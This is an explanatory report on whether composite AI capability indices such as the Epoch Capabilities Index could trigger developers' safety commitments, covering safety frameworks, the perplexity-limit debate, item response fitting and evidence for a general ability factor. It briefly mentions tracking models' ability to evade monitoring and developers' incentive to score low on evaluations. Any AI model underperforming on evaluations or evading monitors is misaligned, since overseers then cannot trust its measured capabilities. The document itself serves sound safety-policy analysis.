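# Composite capability indices as triggers for AI developers' safeguards

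## Safeguard triggers and the case for a single capability number

A capability index is a single number that summarises how well an AI model performs across many benchmarks, which are standard tests of coding, mathematics, science and other skills. The best-known public example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, computes its own version (the AECI), largely from internal benchmarks, and scores on the two scales are not interchangeable.

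Researchers mostly use composite capability indices to chart progress. A more demanding use would be as a trigger, a measured condition on which a developer has promised in advance to act. A company might commit to stronger protections against theft and misuse once any of its models scores above a certain level, or once its scores start rising faster than a certain rate. Whether that promise would be sensible depends on what the index measures and on how well existing triggers work, since the index would have to replace or supplement them.

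### If-then commitments

Developers make promises of this kind in safety frameworks, their published policies on which capabilities require which safeguards. The evaluation group METR compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine. The most common concerns were help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk.

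The post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) describes the logic of the company's original framework as "conditional, or if-then, commitments", under which safeguard Y must be in place when a model can do X. This approach is attractive because people who disagree about whether or when a model will be able to do X can still agree on what should follow if one can.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, lists capabilities that trigger safeguards. The first row of its threshold table covers AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For these systems, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers that block dangerous requests, access controls for trusted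 users with exemptions, rewards for people who find ways around the classifiers, and security controls. Other rows cover novel chemical or biological weapons, AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage, and automated research and development.

The "then" half of the commitment is weaker than it used to be. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February rewrite by the research centre GovAI, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. In the current version, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It reasons that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections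 set the pace. The strength of the promise therefore now depends partly on what Anthropic knows about its competitors, which is one area where a shared capability number might help.

### How a developer decides that X has arrived

The usual method is a hazard-specific evaluation, which tests for one way a model could cause severe harm. For biological weapons, METR describes evaluations in which experts help design the questions and evaluators compare the model's long answers with those of experts. Anthropic has also run uplift trials, which test how much novices benefit from access to a model. These tests have the major advantage of aiming to measure the dangerous capability directly, but they are slow, take up scarce specialists' time, and still require someone to decide what the results mean.

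OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in 2026 illustrates all of this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. High models need adequate safeguards before deployment, and Critical models need them even during development. After tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities, a conclusion that reflected the limits of the evidence as much as the model's abilities. OpenAI then gathered more evidence, ran further evaluations, and designated the model Critical on September 1 in *Path to Astra*. It had concluded that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without a human directing it at every stage.

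Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold, and that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. This uncertainty matters more for a commitment than for ordinary research, because if nobody sets the test in advance, the developer interprets its own promise when it has the most to lose by keeping it.

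A training-compute threshold avoids that problem. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. The industry body Frontier Model Forum, in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), grants that such thresholds are easy to understand and measure. But it warns that they can miss small models with harmful abilities while making evaluators test many large harmless ones, and it recommends them at most as an initial filter. Later evidence suggests that they can miss frontier models too. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports a disclosure by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, many of them far fewer. A rule that applied only from 10^26 operations would have missed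 these models, including some that advanced the frontier.

### The argument over pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) for a different single number. He wanted developers to compare models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training (pretraining). Lower is better, and "pretraining loss" is the same quantity on a logarithmic scale. He suggested that developers promise not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. This is an if-then commitment based on a general measure of progress rather than on a hazard.

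Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea but pointed out that pretraining loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code through reward. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 reports his figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

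Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found the same gap in open-weight models. Among reasoning models that predict text equally well, the ECI rose 52% as fast as it did at the overall open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov does not assume that this holds for closed models, but if it does, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the pace of progress.

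Both results favour an index over loss, but both also rely on an index as the measure of capability. They show that perplexity and the index diverge, but concluding that perplexity is the worse measure requires already trusting the index. That trust seems reasonable for GPT-4o and o1, since developers built reasoning models like o1 to solve harder problems, but the index's validity in general still needs to be shown.

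### What an index would add

An index is cheap to produce because developers already run many of the relevant benchmarks for each release, and combining the scores costs almost nothing compared with a trial with human novices. An index is also continuous, so developers can extrapolate from it. A hazard-specific evaluation often ends in a verdict of "below the threshold" or "cannot rule it out", whereas an index gives every model a score, including models far from any threshold. Suppose the best model scores 150, the threshold is 160, and the frontier gains ten points a year. The developer then has about a year to build the safeguards required at the threshold. If growth doubles, it has six months. The forecast is only as reliable as the trend, but a developer needs some forecast to plan a security upgrade.

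A composite index also makes companies easier to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected to Pachocki's plan on the grounds that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per piece and would make them look closer to any fixed limit. Benchmarks that score finished answers avoid this problem.

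Comparability bears directly on the competitor problem. Anthropic promises in its policy to delay development as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model past its automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one. It also warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether such a scenario applies. A common index would supply some of that information, but not all of it, because outsiders can score only the models they can access. The public learned about some of Anthropic's unreleased models because the company chose to include them in its published charts. 机器之心 reports that the charts show three such models, from August, September and November 2026, the last of them well above the strongest Claude model on the market.

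Another argument for an index is that it limits developers' discretion. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a perplexity limit open to gaming, but less so than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because the limit at least involves a concrete metric. The same applies to an index, although tying obligations to it changes developers' incentives. They already gain from high benchmark scores, which help to sell models, but once a high score brings an expensive obligation, they also have a reason to score low.

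### The premises

These are real advantages of having a single number, but the number can work as a safeguard trigger only if five further conditions hold.

1. Benchmark scores reflect a common ability. If models that excelled at coding did no better than others at chemistry or law, two models with the same index could have very little in common, and a line on the scale would pick out no particular kind of model.
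2. The number survives reasonable changes of benchmarks. Somebody has to choose the tests. If an equally defensible selection would put the same model on the other side of the line, the obligation depends on who did the choosing.
3. The number stays readable at the frontier and is free of inflation. A benchmark stops separating the leading models once they all score near its maximum (saturation), and scores can rise without any gain in ability when test questions find their way into training data (contamination). A trigger has to work on the newest and strongest models, where saturation is worst.
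4. The index's level, or its growth, tracks a hazard. People want safeguards because a model might help with a pathogen or break into a power company, and general competence matters here only so far as it goes along with such things.
5. The developer can tie a crossing to a definite action. "We will take this seriously" is not a safeguard.

Statisticians can check the premises about measurement without knowing anything about weapons. The link to a hazard needs separate evidence, because an index could measure general ability very well without being linked to the hazard. How strong the link must be depends on the action. If crossing the threshold only obliges the developer to run hazard-specific evaluations, it is enough that models below the threshold are rarely dangerous. If crossing it automatically triggers burdensome protections, false alarms matter too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI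 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, which is a large burden to impose because of an index that might have changed for reasons unrelated to the hazard.

### Level and rate

A level trigger requires a safeguard to be in place if a single model's index exceeds a set value. A rate trigger uses the index's growth across a series of models. The developer divides the index's yearly growth after some date by its yearly growth before that date, and acts if this slope ratio exceeds a set value such as two.

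The level of a capability index indicates what a given model could do in the world, while the rate at which it rises indicates whether progress is speeding up. If progress is speeding up, perhaps because AI systems now do much of the research, protections that take a year to build may come too late. A developer whose models improved at a steady pace would eventually cross any higher level without setting off a rate trigger. Rapid growth among weak models would set off a rate trigger without crossing the level that triggers safeguards.

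A rate trigger also requires more of the scale than a level trigger does. Suppose three models released a year apart score 100, 110 and 130. Growth rises from ten points a year to twenty, a slope ratio of two. A different but reasonable way of building the index might give 100, 115 and 130. The order is the same, and a line at 120 still separates the last model from the other two, but the slope ratio is now one, so there is no acceleration. A level trigger works if the index puts models in the right order around the line, whereas a rate trigger needs the distances between scores to be meaningful. A developer also needs scores from several models to calculate a change in rate, but can check a level as soon as one model has finished its tests.

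### What the current frameworks use

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are not known to have tied any safeguard to an index level. Anthropic's threshold table contains no index level, but one way to meet its threshold for automated research involves "double the rate of progress" in aggregate capabilities, and Anthropic has used its own index as evidence on whether this has happened. OpenAI defines its High and Critical thresholds by what a model could do or help someone do in a named field, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts risk tiers by hazard: cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is based on Critical Capability Levels, which the company derives from specific paths to severe harm, according to METR's comparison. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, so its wording may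 change. Among the other developers in METR's comparison, xAI and Magic rely most on quantitative benchmarks.

An index could still serve as a trigger at lower capability levels. Anthropic's policy says it may make sense to add "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" that would set off milder versions of the protections against automated research. Google DeepMind already has an early tier of this kind, though it doesn't use an index. An April 2026 update to a post by Google DeepMind (2025) introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which, according to the newsletter summary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, prompt a proportionate assessment once a risk becomes significant but before it becomes critical. European rules would be harder to satisfy with an index alone. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as METR quotes it, asks developers for measurable tiers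 defined by capabilities for each systemic risk, and a general index isn't specific to any one risk.

According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan wants developers to track several measures rather than rely on one number: a model's overall capability after training, its pretraining loss, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

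## How an item response model turns benchmark scores into one number

No AI model has been run on every benchmark. Developers choose which scores to publish, independent testers concentrate on new models, and there is little reason to run old models on new benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index using 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible scores. A plain average of the available scores would favour models that were run on easier benchmarks.

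Examiners have the same problem when pupils sit different papers, and the ECI borrows their solution.

### Pupils who sat different papers

Suppose a school sets two maths tests. Ben takes only the first and gets 60%. Cara takes only the second and gets 55%. Ben's mark is higher, but the second test may have been harder, so we can't tell from these two marks alone who is better at maths.

A third candidate, Ann, sat both papers and got 70% on the first and 40% on the second. Her marks suggest that the second paper was much harder. Ben did worse than Ann on the paper they shared, and Cara did better than Ann on the other one, so Cara is probably the strongest of the three. Ann might have had a bad day, but bad days tend to average out when the papers share many candidates. Two papers can also be compared without a candidate in common, as long as each shares candidates with a third paper.

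Item response theory (IRT) assigns each candidate an ability and each question a difficulty, both on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between them. Statisticians estimate the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the candidates' marks. In a capability index, the candidates are AI models.

Traditional IRT uses individual questions, which a candidate gets right or wrong. Ho and colleagues instead used each model's average score on a whole benchmark, because question-level results are unavailable for many benchmarks. This let them include far more benchmarks, but it also means that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would give it about twice the weight in the fit without adding any new information.

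### The formula

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the relationship between a model, a benchmark and a score as:

expected score = σ(α_b[C_m − D_b])

C_m is the capability of model m, which becomes its ECI once Epoch AI has put it on the published scale. D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and the slope α_b determines how fast the expected score rises with capability. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the input to σ is zero and σ(0) is one half, so a benchmark's difficulty is the index level at which the expected score is 50%.

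If both school papers have a slope of 1, Ann's marks imply that the second paper is 1.25 units harder than the first. Cara's estimated ability is then 1.05 units above Ben's, and her expected mark on the first paper, which she never sat, is 81%.

AI benchmarks differ in slope as well as difficulty. Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21.

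| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

(The slopes in the table are rounded, so anyone who recomputes it will get 24% instead of 25% in one cell.)

ARC-AGI sharply separates models close to 145 but is not much use for models far from that level. WeirdML separates neighbouring models less well but covers a much wider range. An index needs both kinds of benchmark at many difficulties, since each one is informative over only part of the scale.

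### From a score back to an index level

A developer that wants to know whether a model has crossed a line has to use the formula in reverse. If s is the observed score, the index level it implies is:

C = D + (1/α) × ln(s/(1 − s))

A score of 70% implies a level of 156.0 on WeirdML but 149.4 on ARC-AGI, even though the two benchmarks are equally difficult. The levels differ because a model has to be well above WeirdML's difficulty before its expected score reaches 70%.

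The same formula gives the effect of measurement error. Near 50%, a change of one percentage point in the score moves the implied level by 0.04/α index points, or 0.5 on WeirdML and 0.19 on ARC-AGI. If a different prompt or an unlucky run changes the score by five percentage points, the implied level moves by about 2.5 points on WeirdML and about 1 on ARC-AGI. Close to 0% or 100%, the same error moves the implied level much further.

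In practice, the index combines scores from several benchmarks. If the difficulties and slopes stay fixed and the only evidence is those two scores of 70%, the level with the smallest total squared error is about 150.5. This is much closer to ARC-AGI's 149.4 than to WeirdML's 156.0 because a small change in level changes the expected ARC-AGI score more. Steeper benchmarks therefore carry more weight, even though nobody chose that weighting. If a safeguard applied from 155, the WeirdML score alone would trigger it, but the two scores together would not.

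### How Epoch AI fits the index

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models, none released before 2023. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, including the GPQA Diamond science questions and several versions of FrontierMath. It takes scores for another 32 from outside leaderboards. The remaining 14 are mostly older tests whose scores come from the developers' own reports. Developers can cherry-pick what they report, so Epoch AI relies on the other 45 benchmarks to limit that bias, since those results appear whether or not the model does well.

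Before fitting the item response model, Epoch AI puts all the scores on a scale from 0 to 1. An AI model that guesses at random on a four-option test will get about 25%, so a raw score of 25% becomes 0 and a raw score of 70% becomes 0.6. Epoch AI also corrects for benchmarks with a known rate of faulty questions. The first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% across its three easier tiers, which makes the highest achievable score 57%, so a raw score of 40% becomes about 0.7. This correction is only as accurate as the estimated error rate. If a model has results on both the old and the corrected version, Epoch AI uses only the corrected one.

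Many models can run with more or less thinking time, or through different providers. For each benchmark, Epoch AI takes the best score across all such settings that share a model name and release date. This suits a safeguard trigger, because someone trying to misuse a model can also choose its strongest setting. But scores are noisy, and the best of six results tends to be higher than the best of two, so models tested in more settings get a small advantage.

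A model needs at least four rescaled scores between 0.1 and 0.9 to enter the fit. Epoch AI then keeps all of that model's scores, including those near 0 or 1. A developer's new model may therefore have no index until someone has run it on at least four benchmarks where it scores between 0.1 and 0.9 after rescaling.

Epoch AI then has to estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, because a benchmark's estimated difficulty depends on the estimated capabilities of the models that took it, and vice versa. Each benchmark also has its own noise level, so there are more than 400 unknowns. Epoch AI fits them to the scores alone, without using release dates, developers or training compute, so a steady rise in the index over time is not built into the method.

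Epoch AI uses Bayesian estimation. It starts with a range of possible values and calculates how plausible each combination is given the scores, rather than looking for the single best set. The starting range for capabilities and difficulties is wide and flat, so the scores largely determine the result. Software then draws thousands of combinations, selecting plausible ones more often. Each combination contains a value for every model and every benchmark.

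To judge plausibility, Epoch AI needs to know how much a score can be expected to vary around its expected value. It sets the score's standard deviation to 2n√(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the expected score and n is the benchmark's standard deviation when μ is one half. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, it is 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%, because scores near the maximum have little room to vary. The noise follows a beta distribution, which can't produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI replaces scores of 0 and 1 with 0.001 and 0.999.

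A model's published ECI is its average across the draws. The 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the draws, so if the statistical model is right, there is a 90% probability that the capability lies inside it. These intervals can be wide enough to matter for a trigger. In September 2026, shortly before adopting the Bayesian method, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's o1-mini a score of 136.6 with a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0. The interval's five-point width equals about four months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. A trigger set at 137 would have been above the model's score but below the top of its interval.

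In such cases, a developer could use the share of draws in which the model lies above 160 as the estimated probability that it has crossed a line at 160, and promise to act once that probability exceeds, say, 25%. The developer would then act earlier when the evidence was thin, which seems sensible if missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. The interval doesn't include uncertainty about the choice of benchmarks, the S-shaped curve or the use of a single capability number.

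### The two anchors

The formula does not fix the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the expected scores stay the same. They also stay the same if every capability and difficulty is doubled and every slope is halved.

Epoch AI resolves this by convention. It stretches and shifts each draw so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet sits at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150:

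ECI = 130 + 20 × (C_m − C_Sonnet)/(C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

Ho and colleagues used a different scale, on which the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81, GPT-5 2.65 and OpenAI's o3 2.51. The formula converts o3's value to 146.7. Epoch AI put o3 at 147.1 in September 2026, after adding many more models and benchmarks.

The anchors have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. A change in the estimated gap between the anchors can therefore move a model across a fixed threshold. Suppose new test results widened that gap from 0.84 to 0.90 on the older scale, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and all the other models stayed where they were. A model at 160 would fall to 158, while a model at 140 would lose less than a point, so the newest models would move the most. A developer's model could cross a threshold of 160 one month and fall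 back below it the next without being retested.

Epoch AI says that scores may shift slightly whenever new data are added to the joint fit, even for models whose own data haven't changed, and that it may revisit the anchors. These changes matter little for a chart of progress. But a developer that ties a commitment to the index would have to specify a particular version of the fit, or state in advance what happens to the obligation when a revision moves a model across the threshold.

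### What has changed since the 2025 paper

The formula is the same as in the paper by Ho and colleagues, but the fitting procedure is new. Ho and colleagues used least squares, choosing the values that minimised the squared differences between predicted and observed scores, with a small penalty on large values to keep the fit stable. They anchored the scale to a benchmark instead of two models, giving WinoGrande, an old test of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They required scores on at least four benchmarks but didn't require four of them to fall in the informative middle range.

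Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry announced the Bayesian version on November 4, 2026, in a report listed on Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry* page. Their stated reasons are better-justified uncertainty estimates and the ability to compare models directly. Each draw includes a score for every model, so anyone with the draws can count how often one model scores higher than another.

Least squares counts a ten-point miss the same whether the expected score is 50% or 95%. Under the new noise formula, on a benchmark with a noise level of ten points, the same miss is more surprising at 95%, where it is 2.3 standard deviations, than at 50%, where it is one.

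Only the versions of the index limited to maths or software engineering still use the older procedure. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that they take difficulties and slopes from the Bayesian fit, then estimate each model's capability by least squares. Their uncertainty intervals come from refitting to randomly resampled scores.

### Two simpler ways to combine scores

Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models, calculates its widely used Intelligence Index without an item response model. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the index as a weighted average of nine evaluations. Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for 25%. Coding's share is made up of FrontierCode 2.0 (15%) and Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%).

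One of the nine, AA-Briefcase, produces an Elo rating, the kind of score used in chess, partly by having judges compare pairs of models' work. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000 to get a number it can average, so a rating of 1,000 becomes 25%. It freezes this number when a model joins the index so that models added later don't change it. The ECI leaves out benchmarks that report only Elo ratings because its formula requires scores between 0 and 1.

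A weighted average has advantages as a trigger because anyone can see the weights and redo the sum, and a new model doesn't change the scores of old ones. Artificial Analysis also runs the tests itself under standard conditions, whereas the ECI mixes results from many testers. But a weighted average requires every model to take the same tests. When those become too easy and the company replaces them, the new average measures something else, and a threshold of 60 under the old version has no obvious equivalent under the new one. A commitment meant to last several years would need scores that stay comparable when tests are replaced, and an item response fit can provide them if enough models have taken both the old and new tests.

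The two methods also differ in how much an improvement counts. Raising a model's FrontierCode score from 40% to 50% adds 1.5 points to its Intelligence Index, and so does raising it from 85% to 95%. Under the logistic curve, the second improvement represents three times as much capability as the first.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a compromise between the two. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models, called the first principal component, which can serve as an index. As in IRT, the weights come from the data. But PCA assumes that scores rise in a straight line with the component, which ignores each benchmark's floor and ceiling. Standard PCA also needs a complete table of scores, so the analyst has to fill the gaps or drop models and tests. Nor does it place benchmark difficulty on the same scale as model capability, so it can't be used to predict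 the score at a given index level.

The choice between an item response model and principal component analysis may make little difference to the broad ranking. Ho and colleagues cite Greg Burnham's analysis of essentially the same data, in which the first principal component roughly matched their capability estimates and the second separated coding from vision and maths.

### How well the model fits

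Ho and colleagues tested their model by cross-validation, hiding some of the scores and predicting them from the rest. They report an R² of 0.86, meaning that the predictions accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. The mean squared error was 0.0098, so a typical prediction was off by about ten percentage points.

That is good for a method that gives each model one number, but a single score is still weak evidence. Near 50%, a ten-point error in the score shifts the implied index level by five points on a benchmark like WeirdML and by about two on one like ARC-AGI. If the errors are independent, averaging four such scores halves the index error, to 2.5 points for benchmarks like WeirdML and about one for those like ARC-AGI. The index can therefore be quite uncertain for a model with only the minimum four scores.

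A different curve, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, fit about equally well, with an R² of 0.87. This is reassuring about the ranking of models, since both curves put higher scorers higher, but it makes the distances between models less certain. On the straight line, going from 85% to 95% takes as much capability as going from 40% to 50%, instead of three times as much. If the scores don't show which curve is right, the spacing between models depends partly on a choice the statistician made before looking at the data, which is a problem mainly for rate triggers.

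The fit was better on benchmarks with more scores, with an average R² of 0.71 on those with more than 25 and 0.81 on those with more than 40. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues took these differences as weak evidence that developers optimise for different skills.

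The difficulty estimates were least certain for the newest benchmarks, which matter most for placing the strongest models. Few models did well on them, so most scores lay on the flat lower part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues thought the fit probably overestimated how hard the benchmarks were.

A more demanding check is whether the index predicts something outside the benchmarks that went into it. Ho and colleagues used METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with a given probability. The researchers fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models with published time horizons, and tested it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the science test GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 0.62 across the 18 individual benchmarks with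 enough data. The R² for FrontierMath was 0.97, but that was based on only about ten models, which makes a high figure much easier to get.

So the combined benchmarks captured something that carried over to a separate set of tasks, mostly in software. This check would be less convincing today, because Epoch AI has since added METR's time horizons to the ECI, which means they are no longer independent evidence for it.

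A straight-line forecast of the frontier, using only data up to September 2024, also did reasonably well, though it slightly underestimated the following year. Ho and colleagues had deliberately chosen a difficult cutoff, just as the first reasoning models appeared. With the full data set, they estimated that the frontier was rising by 0.55 of their units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points. At that rate, the frontier would rise from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to 164 or 165 in mid-September 2026. The top model on Epoch AI's index at that point was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with a score of 166.

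The one successful year suggests that a developer could have used the index to predict roughly a year ahead. But one year isn't enough to establish that the trend will hold, and the 2024 miss shows that a new training method can disrupt it.

### What a point means

The ECI scale has no natural unit and its zero is arbitrary, so a score of 150 is not 15% better than a score of 130. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning that in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but this depends on the assumed curve.

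Points on the index translate into expected benchmark scores. A rise of ten points takes a model's expected score from 50% to about 69% on WeirdML, and from 50% to about 89% on ARC-AGI. On a benchmark that is already very easy for the model, or far too hard for it, the same rise might change the expected score very little.

Data Epoch AI published with an earlier version of the index show this for real models. The original GPT-4, with an index score of about 126, scored 92% on the school-level problems of GSM8K but 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition maths problems. At 144, o3 scored 84% on the competition problems and 10% on the much harder FrontierMath. GPT-5, at 150, scored only three percentage points higher than o3 on the competition problems but reached 25% on FrontierMath.

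Models with similar index values can still score very differently on a single benchmark. In the same data, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking had index values of 133.6 and 135.4, but scored 9% and 58%, respectively, on the competition problems.

A developer could still make a threshold more concrete by publishing the expected benchmark scores for it. By Epoch AI's figures, a threshold of 160 corresponds to about 76% on WeirdML and 96% on ARC-AGI. Index gains can also be translated into time horizons. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain was associated with roughly a doubling of the length of task a model could complete.

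## Whether benchmark scores reflect one general ability

Under the ECI's formula, two models with the same index have the same expected score on every benchmark, and any difference between their actual scores counts as noise. A trigger relies on the same assumption, because a developer that promises to act at an index of 155 is treating all models at 155 alike.

### When one number is enough

A set of benchmarks is one-dimensional if, among models with the same index, knowing a model's score on one benchmark doesn't help anyone predict its score on another. In symbols, for any two benchmarks a and b:

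P(s_a | C, s_b) = P(s_a | C)

Here s_a and s_b are the model's scores and C is its capability. If the condition holds, then among models at ECI 150, those that beat their expected score on FrontierMath are no more likely than the others to beat their expected score on a different maths test. If they are more likely to, the models differ in mathematical ability in a way the index doesn't capture. A high correlation between benchmarks across all models doesn't show that the condition holds, because strong models beat weak ones on almost every benchmark.

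Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI systems systematically violate this condition. A model's answers shift in non-random ways with the phrasing of a question, the sampling settings and the surrounding prompt. A model that does badly with one prompt format would lose points on every benchmark that uses it, so those scores would fall together even if there were only one ability. Real benchmark data will therefore never be strictly one-dimensional. The important questions for a trigger are how much correlation a single ability leaves unexplained, and whether that correlation separates skills people care about, such as mathematics and agentic work (long tasks in which a model uses tools and takes many steps by itself).

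### The evidence for a common factor

Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median correlation across all pairs was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category (maths, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so subject matter makes little difference.

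The analysis covers 15 or 17 benchmarks (Epoch AI gives both figures), and some pairs may share as few as five models. Two random rankings of five models would have a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The median correlation between benchmarks is steadier because it summarises more than a hundred pairs. Epoch AI also found a median correlation of 0.90 between the ECI and the individual benchmarks, with a range of 0.46 to 0.96, but this is weaker evidence because the index is computed from those same benchmarks.

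Psychologists have known of a similar pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists study this pattern with factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden variables that could explain the correlations among many tests. In people, a general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in test performance, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023). The paper applied the same method to 12 tests and 591 language models, filtered from 3,862 to remove near-copies, and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation, along with a narrower factor for subject knowledge and reading.

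*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) reports a similar result for 77 models that had only been pretrained. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variation and was roughly an average of all the benchmarks. Adding two more components, for reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%. These two studies aren't fully independent, since both used some of the same tests, such as HellaSwag, GSM8K and MMLU.

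Newer studies also find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues ran 65 models on 163 tasks themselves, which avoids missing scores and differences between testers. One factor explained almost 70% of the variance. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) reports a dominant general factor even within a single exam, based on 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, though with only 29 models.

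### Shared growth over time

Benchmark scores could correlate without reflecting one general ability. Newer models usually have more training compute, better data and better methods, so two unrelated skills could rise together across several years of releases. Similarly, children with bigger feet know more words because they are older.

The trend is strong enough to matter. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports rank correlations between release date and success of 0.94 for hacking challenges, 0.87 for both FrontierMath and TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line), and 0.73 for Humanity's Last Exam. HealthBench, a medical benchmark, was an exception at 0.07. If two benchmarks each correlated with release date at 0.85 and were otherwise unrelated, they would correlate with each other at about 0.72, almost exactly Epoch AI's median.

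Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* acknowledges this problem. METR's time horizons cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart rank the same way on almost any test. According to the article, this helps explain why time horizons and FrontierMath scores correlate so highly even though current models differ on them. Epoch AI's published correlations don't adjust for date or compute, and neither do the factor analyses described so far.

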